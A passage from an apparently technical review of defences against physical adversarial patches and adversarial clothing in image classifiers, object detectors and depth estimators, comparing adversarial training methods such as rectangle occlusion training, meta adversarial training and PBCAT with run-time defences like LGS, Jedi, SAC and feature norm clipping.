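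Still, computing time shaped how researchers designed these methods. Wu and colleagues considered running a full attack at every possible position, the most thorough search. A rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels fits into a 224-pixel-square face photo in 21,875 positions, so 50 steps at each would take about 1.1 million passes per photo. They considered this too slow and used the grey rectangle instead. A faster version tested only a shortlist of positions where the gradient was large. On stop signs with adversarial stickers, the classifier scored over 90% after training with the full grey-rectangle search and about 85% with the shortlist.

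More computation doesn't always make a classifier more robust, though. Rao and colleagues compared training methods that were each allowed 50 forward passes per attack. On CIFAR-10, the classifier trained on randomly placed patches made errors on 35.7% of attacked images, compared with 56.5% for the one trained with a full position search. Even with 125 forward passes, the full search left an error rate of 45.1%. But on German traffic signs, a limited position search had an error rate of 10.4%, compared with 20.0% for random placement.

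### One pattern for many images

The largest figures in this section are all based on computing a separate attack for every image. Universal patterns, which each work on many images, take longer to compute, but a defender needs far fewer of them.

Suppose a defender spends eight GPU-hours at the start of each epoch computing one universal pattern against the current detector, then pastes it into all the training images. Over 48 epochs this adds 384 GPU-hours, close to the 352 that PBCAT's whole training run took. Sharing one pattern across all the images would therefore only about double the compute needed for training, whereas computing a separate attack for each image looked impossible.

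The problem then is a lack of variety. With 16 images per batch, the detector would go through about 7,400 weight updates before it met a new pattern, so it could easily overfit. Metzen and colleagues' single changing patch is an imperfect warning, because they improved it by only one step at a time, and a detector might learn more from a pattern optimised for eight hours. Nobody seems to have published a test of this scheme on a detector.

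The cost therefore depends on how many patterns are enough. Metzen and colleagues used 1,000 for a classifier with 200 classes and ten for a detector with four. Ten new patterns per epoch at eight hours each would take 3,840 GPU-hours, or 20 days on eight cards. Lee and colleagues' faster generator, at 2.1 hours per patch, would cut that to about five days. Cost is a minor obstacle at that scale, but a thousand new patterns per epoch at eight hours each would take 44 GPU-years, which is a serious obstacle.

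Defenders could also train on quick attacks made for individual images and hope that the protection extends to universal patterns. The evidence conflicts. Rao and colleagues found that their training cut the error rate under one universal attack from 74.8% to 9.1%. When Metzen and colleagues trained on per-image patches, their classifier's accuracy was only 6% against the strongest universal patch. They used larger patches than Rao and colleagues (14% of the image instead of 6%), tested with a wide range of attacks, and took only five steps to make each training patch instead of 25. Metzen and colleagues argue that attacks starting from scratch would need many more steps to be strong enough, which again suggests that the amount of computation is the obstacle.

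### Cheaper adversarial training

Adversarial training against digital attacks has become considerably faster. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods on the same network and data. On CIFAR-10, standard PGD training took just under two hours (6,954 seconds), while most methods that use a single attack step took between 30 and 50 minutes.

The best fast methods were almost as robust as the best version of PGD training, which averages the network's weights over time. One of them scored 50.0% against AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, after 2,605 seconds of training, while PGD training with weight averaging scored 50.5% after 7,027 seconds. PBCAT borrows a technique called "free" adversarial training, which took 1,979 seconds in this benchmark. "Free" training was as robust as PGD training without weight averaging, at 44.3%, but scored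 ten percentage points lower on clean images.

Single-step training can also fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the model's robustness suddenly drops to almost zero during training while its accuracy on clean images stays high. In Pan and Yao's tests, one method meant to prevent this averaged 32.5% accuracy against AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

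Other researchers save time by attacking only some of the images. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), attacking a selected 20% of the images cut training time on Tiny ImageNet from 230 to 114 minutes and gave better robustness than attacking all of them. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) reports a smaller reduction on CIFAR-10, from 256 to 199 minutes. This is a factor of 1.3, although the paper describes the saving as nearly twofold.

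*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) avoids computing attacks during training. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, an epoch took about as long as one with 2.8 PGD steps, which is 8.7 times faster than one with the usual 40. The paper calls this a constant-factor saving. Using fewer attack steps also saves only so much, because even single-step adversarial training takes twice as many passes as ordinary training, by the count in *SORA* (2026).

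Attacking a fifth of the images and making each attack three times faster would reduce the computation from 648 GPU-years to 43, which is still too much to make full physical attacks practical in training. None of these methods addresses the main source of computation in a physical attack, which is averaging over many views.

These experiments also used images no more than 64 pixels wide. Li and colleagues trained their detectors on images whose shorter side was 800 pixels, so each pass took far more computation. In practice, the faster methods have made it feasible to train detectors against simulated attacks, as PBCAT's use of "free" training shows.

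### Clean accuracy, backbones and training collapse

Adversarial training has drawbacks that would remain even if attacks took no time to compute, such as lower accuracy on clean images. When Wu and colleagues trained a face recogniser on whole-image digital attacks, the most robust versions scored below 70% on clean faces, while the original scored nearly 99%. Their rectangle-based training did much less damage, lowering the traffic-sign classifier's clean accuracy from 98.7% to about 95%. PBCAT lowered a detector's AP50 on clean photos of people only from 96.2% to 95.4%.

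Some classifiers trained against patches lose no accuracy on clean images. Rao and colleagues' patch-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers had clean error rates between 8.7% and 10.1%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary classifier. Patch training raised the clean accuracy of Metzen and colleagues' classifier from 55% to 59%, but when they used the same method against faint patterns covering the whole image, clean accuracy fell to 48%. The loss seems to come mainly from training on whole-image changes, so it is a weak explanation for the lack of defences against patches.

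Developers usually train a detector's backbone, the part of the network that turns the image into features, first as a classifier on a large dataset. Li and colleagues say that adversarial training of a detector succeeds only if the backbone has already been adversarially trained, for example on ImageNet-1K, a dataset with 1,000 classes. They started from a backbone that another group had published, so their 44 hours don't include the time spent training it. They left out the popular YOLO detectors because no adversarially trained backbone was available for them, and they considered training one beyond the scope of their work.

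Their results give this requirement some support. An earlier method of training on digital attacks, which they reproduced without a robust backbone, reached an AP50 of 1.4% against the clothing pattern AdvTexture, while a newer method with a robust backbone reached 30.5%. But the two methods scored about the same against the printed patch AdvPatch, at 54.6% and 56.1%. Other differences between the methods may explain part of the gap on clothing.

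A robust backbone may not be necessary against every threat. Metzen and colleagues trained a YOLO detector from scratch without one, and their best version had a mean average precision of 0.38 under attack and 0.41 on clean images. Their patches were much easier to defend against than adversarial clothing, since each covered 0.45% of the image and never overlapped a traffic light. Developers can also reuse each other's adversarial training, as Zhang and colleagues did by building their defence on detectors that had already been trained this way elsewhere.

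Training on stronger attacks can fail outright, and this is the hardest problem to blame on a lack of computing time. Li and colleagues doubled the width of the patches they used in training, expecting better protection against patterns that cover large areas, but AP50 fell from 50.8% to 24.6% against AdvTexture and from 78.3% to 63.4% against AdvPatch. They suspect that the model had too little capacity and that the larger patches covered too much of the object. Wei and colleagues also report that patch training works poorly on small models. A larger model might help with capacity, though it would take more computation to train, but faster attacks would not restore the parts of an object that a patch has covered.

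## The case for training on cheap simulated attacks

Defences may lag partly because defenders trained their models on the wrong attack, so computing time may not be the main reason. Wu and colleagues argued this in 2019, when most adversarial training used l-infinity attacks, which change every pixel faintly and look nothing like a sticker. If this mismatch is the main problem, training on an attack that only roughly resembles a sticker might be enough, without fully simulating printing, lighting and changes of view.

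### The usual defences against glasses and stickers

Wu and colleagues tested existing defences against digital versions of two well-known physical attacks. For the first, they pasted Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames onto photos of ten people, covering 6.5% of each image, and optimised the frames for up to 300 steps. For the second, they pasted Eykholt and colleagues' stickers onto images of 40 stop signs and optimised the stickers for up to 1,000 steps. The attacker had full access to the model, and any wrong answer counted as a success.

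The defences were l-infinity adversarial training, with limits from 4 to 32, and randomized smoothing. Randomized smoothing adds different random noise to each of many copies of an image (Wu and colleagues used 1,000) and returns the classifier's most common answer.

Neither defence worked well on faces. Under strong attacks, the adversarially trained models recognised fewer than 40% of the photos. With smoothing, accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and often fell almost to zero. On stop signs, after 1,000 attack steps, the undefended classifier scored 25%, the best classifier with l-infinity training scored 42.5% and the smoothed classifier scored 62.5%.

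Training on l-infinity attacks might have failed to make the models robust to anything, because such attacks are so hard to resist, or it might have made them robust only to l-infinity attacks. To find out which, Wu and colleagues tested the models against l-infinity attacks. The sign classifier that scored 42.5% against stickers scored 86.8% against l-infinity attacks with a limit of 8, while the undefended classifier scored 24.7%. The researchers concluded that the models did poorly against physical attacks because they had been trained on a different kind of attack.

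This evidence is weaker than it looks, because stickers and faint noise can't be measured on a common scale. At a limit of 16, the largest in its training, the same classifier scored 54.0%, which isn't far above 42.5%. A test with small square patches on faces is more convincing, because there the training made the model easier to fool. When the patches covered 5% of the image, the undefended model recognised 80.7% of the photos and the l-infinity-trained model only 48.3%, although both scored over 94% without patches. On road signs, however, the l-infinity-trained model did better in the same test, by 86.9% to 75.9%.

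### Training on rectangles

Wu and colleagues proposed training on a rectangular occlusion attack instead. The attacker places one small rectangle anywhere in the image and fills it with any pattern. Real attacks come in other shapes, but most also cover a small part of the object, since a larger change would look suspicious. One round of training works as follows for a face photo 224 pixels square and a rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels.

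1. Slide a plain grey rectangle across the photo, five pixels at a time, and run the classifier at each position. About 875 positions fit. Keep the one with the highest loss.
2. Fix the rectangle there and run PGD on the pixels inside it for 30 or 50 steps. The limit is 127.5 levels per pixel, so a pixel that starts at mid-grey can reach any value.
3. Update the weights so that the classifier gives the right answer for the altered photo.

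A faster version replaces most of the search in step 1 with a single gradient calculation. It runs the classifier forwards and backwards once on the clean photo to measure how strongly each pixel affects the loss. It then adds up the squared gradients inside every possible rectangle and tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 positions with the largest totals. For the road-sign images, which are much smaller, it tries only ten positions.

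Both versions assume that a good place for a grey rectangle is also a good place for an adversarial pattern. This is plausible, since covering an important part of a face removes information the classifier uses. In the published examples, the search put rectangles over the eyes and upper lip. But a pattern can also add misleading detail, and the best place for that may be elsewhere.

The next table compares the defences on road signs. Clean accuracy covers 16 types of sign, and the other columns cover the 40 stop signs with adversarial stickers.

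| Defence | Clean accuracy | After 10 attack steps | After 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 42.5% | 25% |
| L-infinity training | 97.0% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.2% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Rectangle training, full search | 92.5% | 92% | 90.5% |
| Rectangle training, shortlist | 95.8% | 85% | 84% |

These are the best results for each defence, and with only 40 signs the choice of settings makes a large difference. Wu and colleagues tried 16 versions of rectangle training, varying the shape, the search and the number of PGD steps. Accuracy after 1,000 attack steps ranged from 71% to 90.5%, and more PGD steps did not consistently help. Even the worst version beat smoothing, so the advantage of rectangle training is fairly secure. A version with only seven PGD steps scored 85%, which suggests the training attack doesn't have to be very strong.

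Training on rectangles also gave some protection against patches of other sizes and shapes. The training rectangles covered about 10% of each face photo. Against patches covering 20%, a model trained with the full search was 81.2% accurate, compared with 9.8% for the undefended model. At 25% coverage, the trained model's accuracy fell to 24.2%. Rectangle training also helped against triangles, circles and a heart covering 8% of the face.

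The training did nothing for faces under l-infinity attacks, where accuracy at a limit of 8 was 0% with or without it. On road signs, it raised accuracy from 24.7% to as much as 46.9%. Adversarial training seems to protect mainly against attacks that resemble those in training. This supports the argument about mismatch, but also means that training a model on small rectangles may not protect it at all against a pattern that covers a whole garment.

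All of these tests were digital. Wu and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on robustness to real objects, since a printed attack also has to work from many viewpoints. That is reasonable, but they didn't check it with printed attacks.

### Better positions and more varied patches

Rao and colleagues looked for a better way to position the patch. Wu and colleagues choose the position before creating the pattern, but Rao and colleagues adjust both together, moving the patch by up to two pixels after each change to the pattern. The patch can therefore drift towards a weak point as its pattern develops.

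The CIFAR-10 experiments used 8×8-pixel patches on 32×32-pixel images and kept them off the central area so that they wouldn't hide the object. Under the strongest attack, an ordinary classifier got every image wrong. With 25 pattern updates per patch, training on randomly placed patches cut the error rate to 63.3%, while training with the full position search cut it to 45.1%.

Rao and colleagues also tested training on patches filled with random colours, which takes much less computation. The error rate was still 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and 79.9% on German traffic signs, where training on computed patches had cut it to 10.4%. A useful proxy attack therefore has to be computed against the model, because training on obstructions alone is not enough.

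Metzen and colleagues concentrated on variety. Their method, meta adversarial training, trains on a changing stock of patches.

1. Draw five patches at random from a stock of 1,000, paste each one at a random position, and keep the one that raises the loss most.
2. Improve this patch with five gradient steps.
3. Train the model on the image with the improved patch.
4. Move the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one.

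The last step uses the formula

$$\Xi \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,\Xi + \sigma\,\xi$$

where $\Xi$ is the stored patch, $\xi$ is the improved one and $\sigma$ is 0.25. If a pixel is 100 in the stored patch and 140 in the improved one, the new stored value is 110. The small move preserves most of what the patch gained from earlier images, so it remains a good starting point for the next one.

Each patch also has its own target. With road signs, for example, one patch would be designed to make the model classify every image as "stop" and another as "yield". Without these targets, many patches could end up exploiting the same weakness in the model.

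The starting patterns had the largest effect on robustness. The classifier scored 53% against the strongest attack when the stock of patterns began as shrunken training photos, but only 23% when it began as random noise. Taking one gradient step instead of five lowered the score only from 53% to 45%. Starting from photos takes almost no extra computing, yet at least here it improved robustness more than taking five times as many steps.

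On the traffic-light detector, the best meta-trained version kept a mean average precision of 0.38 under attack, while the ordinary version fell to 0.09, mostly because it reported traffic lights that weren't there. When Metzen and colleagues optimised new patches against a meta-trained detector, the patches began to resemble traffic lights, and a detector that can be fooled only by such patches has little weakness to exploit.

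### PBCAT: patches plus noise

None of these three methods had a test against adversarial clothing. Li and colleagues designed PBCAT, short for patch-based composite adversarial training, to protect detectors against both patches and textures. Training on large, strong patches had failed, so they combined small, strong changes with faint noise over the whole image:

$$\delta = \mathrm{Apply}(\delta_p \odot M,\; x) + \delta_g, \qquad \|\delta_g\|_\infty \le 4$$

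Here $\delta_p$ is the patch pattern, $M$ selects parts of the patch, and $\delta_g$ is the noise, limited to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale. For a person in a box 60 pixels wide and 80 high, the method works as follows.

1. With a probability of 50%, choose a random position for a square patch, usually near the centre of the box. Its side is 0.28 times the box's diagonal. The diagonal is 100 pixels, so the patch is 28 pixels wide.
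2. Divide the patch into an 8 by 8 grid of 64 sub-patches. Compute the average size of the gradient in each one and keep the 32 with the largest averages.
3. Change the pixels in those 32 sub-patches in the direction that raises the loss, by 8 levels at a time and by no more than 64 in total.
4. Add noise of up to 4 levels to every pixel in the image, also in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Train the detector to find the person in the altered image.

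The random position matters because, if the patch were always at the centre of the box and in proportion to it, the detector could work out the box from the patch without learning to recognise the person.

The selection in step 2 serves the same purpose as Wu and colleagues' shortlist, but it needs no separate trials because the gradient used to change the pixels also shows which parts of the patch most influence the detector.

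These patches are milder than real ones. A pixel that starts at 120 can only take values from 56 to 184, whereas a printed patch can use any colour the printer can produce.

### "Free" adversarial training

PBCAT saves most of its computing time through "free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019. This method uses the same backward pass for both the attack and the weight update.

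Each PBCAT training step runs the model forwards and backwards on the altered images, then uses the weight gradients to update the model and the pixel gradients to update the attack. The next step applies the updated attack to the same images. PBCAT takes eight steps on the same images before it moves on to new ones, and goes through the dataset an eighth as many times to compensate. Eight weight updates therefore take eight forward and backward passes, the same as in ordinary training, compared with 64 for seven-step PGD.

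The attack is always one weight update out of date, though this probably does limited harm. The model also trains on the same images eight times in a row, so the images vary less from one update to the next.

Li and colleagues report that l-infinity training of the same detector took 34 hours on the same eight graphics cards, compared with 44 hours for PBCAT. Adding patches therefore increased the training time by 29%. Most of the increase came from choosing patch locations on the computer's main processor, and moving that work to the graphics cards should shorten training.

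### How well PBCAT works

The main tests used Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. Li and colleagues optimised the printed patch AdvPatch for real photos of people, and the clothing patterns AdvTexture and AdvCaT for a 3D figure rendered against photographed backgrounds. Each attack had full access to the defended detector. The scores are AP50.

| Training | Real photos, no attack | AdvPatch | Rendered figures, no attack | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
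|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| L-infinity | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT's results are the best evidence so far for training on attacks that take little compute to simulate. Its training included no adversarial garments, and its sub-patches and noise look nothing like one. Yet AP50 against both clothing patterns rose from almost zero to more than 50%. The ten defences in the comparison that didn't use adversarial training all scored 6.0% or lower against both patterns.

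The protection is far from complete, as adversarial clothing still cut the detector's AP50 by more than a third. It is also weaker for objects in general. When Li and colleagues attacked all 80 MS-COCO categories with patches covering 1% to 5% of each object's box, PBCAT scored 37.8%, compared with 30.7% for l-infinity training and 18.4% for ordinary training.

The results complicate Wu and colleagues' argument, because l-infinity training did help against clothing attacks. Clothing patterns and l-infinity noise both cover a large area, so faint noise across the whole image may imitate textures better than a strong patch in one place does.

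Results on two other detectors were less consistent. The next table shows AP50 for FCOS, a single-stage detector, and DN-DETR, a transformer-based one.

| Detector and training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS, l-infinity | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| DN-DETR, l-infinity | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
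| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

PBCAT has the highest score in every column for each detector, but the benefit varies widely. On FCOS it added only four points against the printed patch, and on DN-DETR it left AP50 at 16.8% against AdvTexture. L-infinity training made FCOS much worse against the printed patch, as it had done for Wu and colleagues' face recogniser.

Li and colleagues briefly tested the defended Faster R-CNN on real objects, using four videos of people in adversarial clothes supplied by the creators of AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The defended detector found the wearers in most frames, while the undefended one often missed them, but Li and colleagues give no scores. The clothing patterns predate PBCAT, so probably nobody had optimised them against it. The videos show some resistance to existing garments but little about what an attacker could achieve with a new one.

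### Which parts of PBCAT matter

Li and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN with parts of the method left out. The table below adds their result for l-infinity training, which amounts to using the noise alone.

| Training attack | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Noise only (l-infinity training) | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Square patches and noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
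| Random half of the sub-patches, with noise | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Sub-patches with the largest gradients, with noise | 77.6% | 63.3% | 56.4% |

Training on square patches alone brought no improvement over the undefended detector's 37.3%, even against AdvPatch, which is itself a square patch. This is surprising because patch training had greatly improved classifiers, and Li and colleagues don't explain it. The training patches may have been too weak, since they were limited to 64 levels and came from "free" training, but the versions that worked had the same limitation.

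Adding noise to the square patches more than doubled AP50 against AdvPatch, but against clothing the combination did worse than noise alone. The improvement on clothing depends on breaking up the patch and choosing the right pieces. Breaking it up at random raised AP50 against AdvCaT from 19.5% to 47.0%, perhaps because more of the person remained visible. Against AdvTexture, random pieces were worse than a solid square, and only choosing pieces by gradient produced a large improvement.

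The method is also sensitive to its settings. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50% lowered AP50 against AdvTexture to 19.0%, and using single pixels as sub-patches lowered it to 20.4%. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same attacks used for the main results. The chosen settings may therefore suit those attacks unusually well, and AP50 could be lower against a new clothing pattern.

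PBCAT's AP50 against AdvTexture is 60.2% in the main results but 63.3% in the tests of individual parts, with no reason given. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparisons above, but it suggests that differences of two or three points shouldn't be given much weight.

### Repeated rounds of attack and training

No direct successor to PBCAT seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest work is *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), in which Bayer, Becker and colleagues tested what happens when attacker and defender take turns. They optimised one or three patches against YOLOv10, a fast detector, then trained the detector for 100 epochs with those patches pasted onto about a quarter of the people in MS-COCO. They then optimised new patches against the trained detector and repeated the cycle for up to five rounds.

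Bayer and colleagues scored the detectors by average precision at several levels of overlap, a stricter measure than AP50. The original detector scored 0.52 on the baseline, which used plain grey squares to hide part of a person without any adversarial pattern. When each round of training used a single patch, newly optimised patches lowered the score by 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16. The detectors resisted first-round patches better than the original did, but patches from later rounds were much more effective.

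Training on three patches per round worked better, but the detectors partly lost their resistance to older attacks. For example, a detector trained on second-round patches did worse against first-round patches than one trained on the first round. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set solved this. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed in any version for which Bayer and colleagues report it. They conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to protect a detector efficiently.

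That conclusion is too broad for what they tested. Their patches stayed fixed for all 100 epochs, and even the largest training set would have held only 15 patches by the fifth round. Metzen and colleagues update their stock of patches throughout training, and PBCAT computes new changes at every step. So the experiment is better evidence against training on stored attacks than against training on proxy attacks.

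### Simulated views for depth estimation

Proxy attacks can also include some of the changes of view that make physical attacks slow to compute. *Adversarial Training of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation Against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks that estimate the distance to every point in a single camera image. A driver-assistance system can use such a network in place of a laser scanner, but a pattern on the back of a car could then make the car seem further away than it is.

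Adversarial training usually needs the right answer for each image, but many depth networks learn without measured distances, by comparing two views of the same scene. To train such a network on physical attacks, Cheng and colleagues generated the views on a computer instead of putting patterned boards on real streets and photographing them with two cameras for many objects, distances and angles.

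1. Cut out a photo of an object, such as the back of a car, and treat it as a flat board. Choose a distance of 5 to 10 metres and an angle of up to 30 degrees.
2. Paste the board into two street images taken from slightly different positions, calculating where each of its pixels would appear in both.
3. In the first image, change up to a tenth of the board's pixels by any amount, so that the network overestimates the distance.
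4. Use the network's estimates for this altered image to reconstruct the first view from the pixels of the second.
5. Compare the reconstruction with the unaltered first view, and update the weights to reduce the difference.

An error in distance shows up in the reconstruction because near objects shift more between two cameras than distant ones. For two cameras side by side, the shift in pixels is $fB/z$, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the cameras and $z$ is the distance to the object. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a car 7 metres away shifts by 50 pixels and one 14 metres away by 25. If the attack makes the network put the nearer car at 14 metres, the reconstruction takes each of the car's pixels from 25 pixels too far to one side. This distorts the car, and training reduces the distortion by correcting the distance.

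The pattern in step 3 comes from expectation over transformation:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\alpha,b}\left[\frac{1}{D(I')^2}\right] + L_{pixel}$$

$D(I')$ is the estimated distance at each point of the altered image, $\alpha$ is the viewing angle and $b$ is the street background. The first term gets smaller as the estimates grow, so minimising it makes the car seem farther away. The second term penalises the number of changed pixels but not the size of each change. The attacker can therefore use strong colours, as on a printed patch, although the changed pixels don't have to be next to each other.

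Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of attack and two sources of training feedback. The feedback came either from the reconstruction or from the original network's estimates for clean images, which served as labels. The table shows the average error that attacks caused in Monodepth2, a standard depth network.

| Training attack | Feedback | Attack on 1/10 of pixels | Attack on 1/3 of pixels | Square patch |
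|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.08 m | 9.99 m | 2.71 m |
| L-infinity | Original estimates | 1.18 m | 4.09 m | 0.84 m |
| Limited number of pixels | Original estimates | 0.94 m | 2.08 m | 1.35 m |
| L-infinity | Reconstruction | 0.82 m | 4.32 m | 0.40 m |
| Limited number of pixels | Reconstruction | 0.25 m | 0.52 m | 0.39 m |

The full method cut the error from 6.08 metres to 0.25 metres. Its advantage over l-infinity training was greatest against attacks that could change a third of the pixels, but these were the same kind of attack used in its training. Against the patch, which covered a tenth of the object, l-infinity training with the same feedback did just as well. The choice of feedback made more difference in that test than the choice of training attack, which suggests that some of the benefit does not come from matching the attack.

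The average error on ordinary scenes rose only slightly, from 2.13 to 2.16 metres. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024), an extended version of the work, Cheng, Han and colleagues report that adapting an existing network takes about 10 hours on one graphics card, compared with 70 hours to train one from scratch. They argue that a flat board is a reasonable choice because attackers usually stick patches on flat surfaces. It also avoids the rendering that makes clothing attacks so slow.

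The training attacks used far fewer image passes than a real attacker would. The l-infinity version took ten steps with batches of 12 images, or about 120 passes if each step used a full batch, while the clothing attack described earlier took 30,000. The training attacks could also cover a narrower range of views. Cheng and colleagues tested every network at 5 to 30 metres, but the most robust one had trained only at 5 to 10 metres. A distant object covers few pixels, so attacks on it are weak and of little use for training. A defender may therefore not need to average over every view that an attacker has to cover.

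In a physical test, Cheng and colleagues put a printed patch on the back of a real car and filmed the car moving. In the original network's depth map, the patch left a hole where part of the car should have been. The hole disappeared after adversarial training. As with PBCAT, the evidence is images and video, without measured errors.

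## The case for dealing with the attack at run time

Anyone with a detector already running in thousands of cameras has to retrain and replace it to benefit from adversarial training. Run-time defences leave the deployed model largely as it is. Most find the adversarial pattern in each incoming image and remove it before passing the image to the model. The defender also avoids computing an attack for each of the model's training images.

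Most of these defences assume that an adversarial pattern differs from ordinary scenery in some measurable way. They disagree about what the difference is.

### Sharp edges

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, look for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Their method, LGS, works as follows.

1. At each pixel, measure how steeply the brightness changes, and rescale the results so that the flattest pixel in the image scores 0 and the steepest scores 1.
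2. Divide the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. Keep the scores in blocks that average more than 0.1 and set all the others to zero. A straight edge one pixel wide fills only 15 of a block's 225 pixels, so even with the top score it averages 0.07 and LGS leaves it alone.
3. Darken each pixel in proportion to its score:

$$T(x) = x \odot \big(1-\lambda\, g(x)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the score and $\lambda$, usually 2.3, sets the strength. At that value, a pixel with brightness 200 and a score of 0.3 drops to 62, and any pixel with a score above about 0.43 turns black.

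Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) needs no training and no attack examples. On ImageNet photos, patches covering 4% of the image cut a classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 0.8%, and LGS brought it back to 69.4%. On clean photos, LGS lowered accuracy to 71.1%. The attacker in this test didn't know about the defence.

### High entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for disorder instead, which they measure by Shannon entropy:

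$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of pixels in a small window with the value $v$. A window of one colour has an entropy of 0 bits, one that is half black and half white has 1 bit, and one with all 256 grey levels in equal numbers has 8 bits. The patches they examined had a mean entropy at least about 30% higher than that of natural images. When they optimised a patch starting from a plain square, its entropy rose quickly and ended up close to that of random noise. They think this happens because a patch has to pack a lot of information into a small area to outweigh the rest of the image, though they say this still needs a theoretical proof.

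Jedi uses this in four steps.

1. Slide a window across the image and compute the entropy at each position.
2. Keep the positions above a threshold, which depends on the entropy of typical clean images and of the current image. A leafy street therefore gets a different threshold from a bare corridor.
3. Discard small scattered spots, which are mostly the edges of objects. Pass the rest to an autoencoder, here a small network that fills in incomplete blobs to make a whole patch shape.
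4. Paint over that shape from the outside inwards, using the colours of nearby pixels.

The autoencoder trains only on outlines showing the sizes, shapes and likely positions of patches. Tarchoun and colleagues made these outlines by placing a patch on some images and recording the area it covered.

Jedi worked best in scenes with little visual clutter. On indoor footage, a patch cut a person detector's average precision from 91.5% to 39.6%, and Jedi restored it to 88.2%. On outdoor photos, which are naturally more cluttered, average precision fell from 53.2% to 12.2% and recovered only to 28.0%.

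### Learning what patches look like

A defender can also train a second network to recognise patches. *Segment and Complete* (2021), or SAC, trains a segmenter to mark every pixel that belongs to a patch, and the training includes attacks on the segmenter itself. At run time, a second step expands the segmenter's rough mask to cover the whole patch, and SAC then removes everything under the mask. The second step guarantees that the whole patch is removed if the rough mask differs from the true one in few enough pixels, but an attacker who fools the segmenter badly enough breaks that condition.

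Several later methods follow the same plan. *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) relies on patches being highly textured and sets the pixels of a detected patch to zero. NAPGuard (2024) trains a detector to find patches, including naturalistic ones that look like ordinary pictures. PAD (2024) looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings and gets their exact outlines from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model.

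A trained patch finder depends heavily on the patches in its training set. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, built a set of 94,000 images with 94 different patches, used part of it to retrain three defences, and tested them on AdvCloak, a patch left out of the training. Retraining SAC raised a detector's AP50 against AdvCloak from 4.2% to 71.3%. NAPGuard improved from 52.2% to 73.2%, but Ad-YOLO, a detector that treats patches as one more class of object, improved only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

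These methods still require computing attacks, but far fewer. If each of the 94 patches took 49.4 hours, the longest time measured for a patch so far, the whole set would take about 190 GPU-days, compared with 13.5 GPU-years for one epoch of one-hour attacks on MS-COCO. The defender can also reuse the patches, or download somebody else's, because they attack a different network from the one being trained. The saving is smaller if the defender also trains the patch finder against new attacks on that finder, as SAC does.

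### Large signals inside the network

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, look for the patch inside the classifier. Partway through the network, the image is represented by a coarse grid with a list of numbers, called a feature vector, at each position. Many classifiers average these vectors over the grid before choosing a class. A small patch can control the average only if the vectors at its position have very large norms (lengths), and Yu and colleagues found that they usually do.

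Their method, feature norm clipping (FNC), shortens any vector that is much longer than average:

$$g_{i,j} = \frac{f_{i,j}}{\lVert f_{i,j}\rVert}\,\min\big(\lVert f_{i,j}\rVert,\; \alpha\,\overline{\lVert f\rVert}\big)$$

Here $f_{i,j}$ is the vector at one position, $\overline{\lVert f\rVert}$ is the average length over the grid, and $\alpha$ is about 1.1. Suppose the patch produces a vector of length 500 at one position in a grid of 49, and the other 48 vectors have length 10. The average length is 20, so FNC shortens the patch's vector to 22. This reduces the patch's share of the total length from just over half to less than a twentieth.

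On ImageNet, patches covering 5% of the image reduced a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy to 0.3%. With FNC, accuracy under attack was 59.6%, even though the attacker optimised the patches against the defended classifier. FNC also lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.1% to 73.3%. It has no weights to train and needs no attack examples, but the developer has to insert it at several points in the network and run the training data through the network once more to adjust some statistics.

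The explanation holds only if the patch is small. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points when Yu and colleagues stretched the patch until its width was four times its height. Adversarial clothing covers much more of an object, so it relies less on producing a few extreme values. APE, a similar method for detectors, has little effect against such clothing, as the results below show.

### Diffusion models and defensive borders

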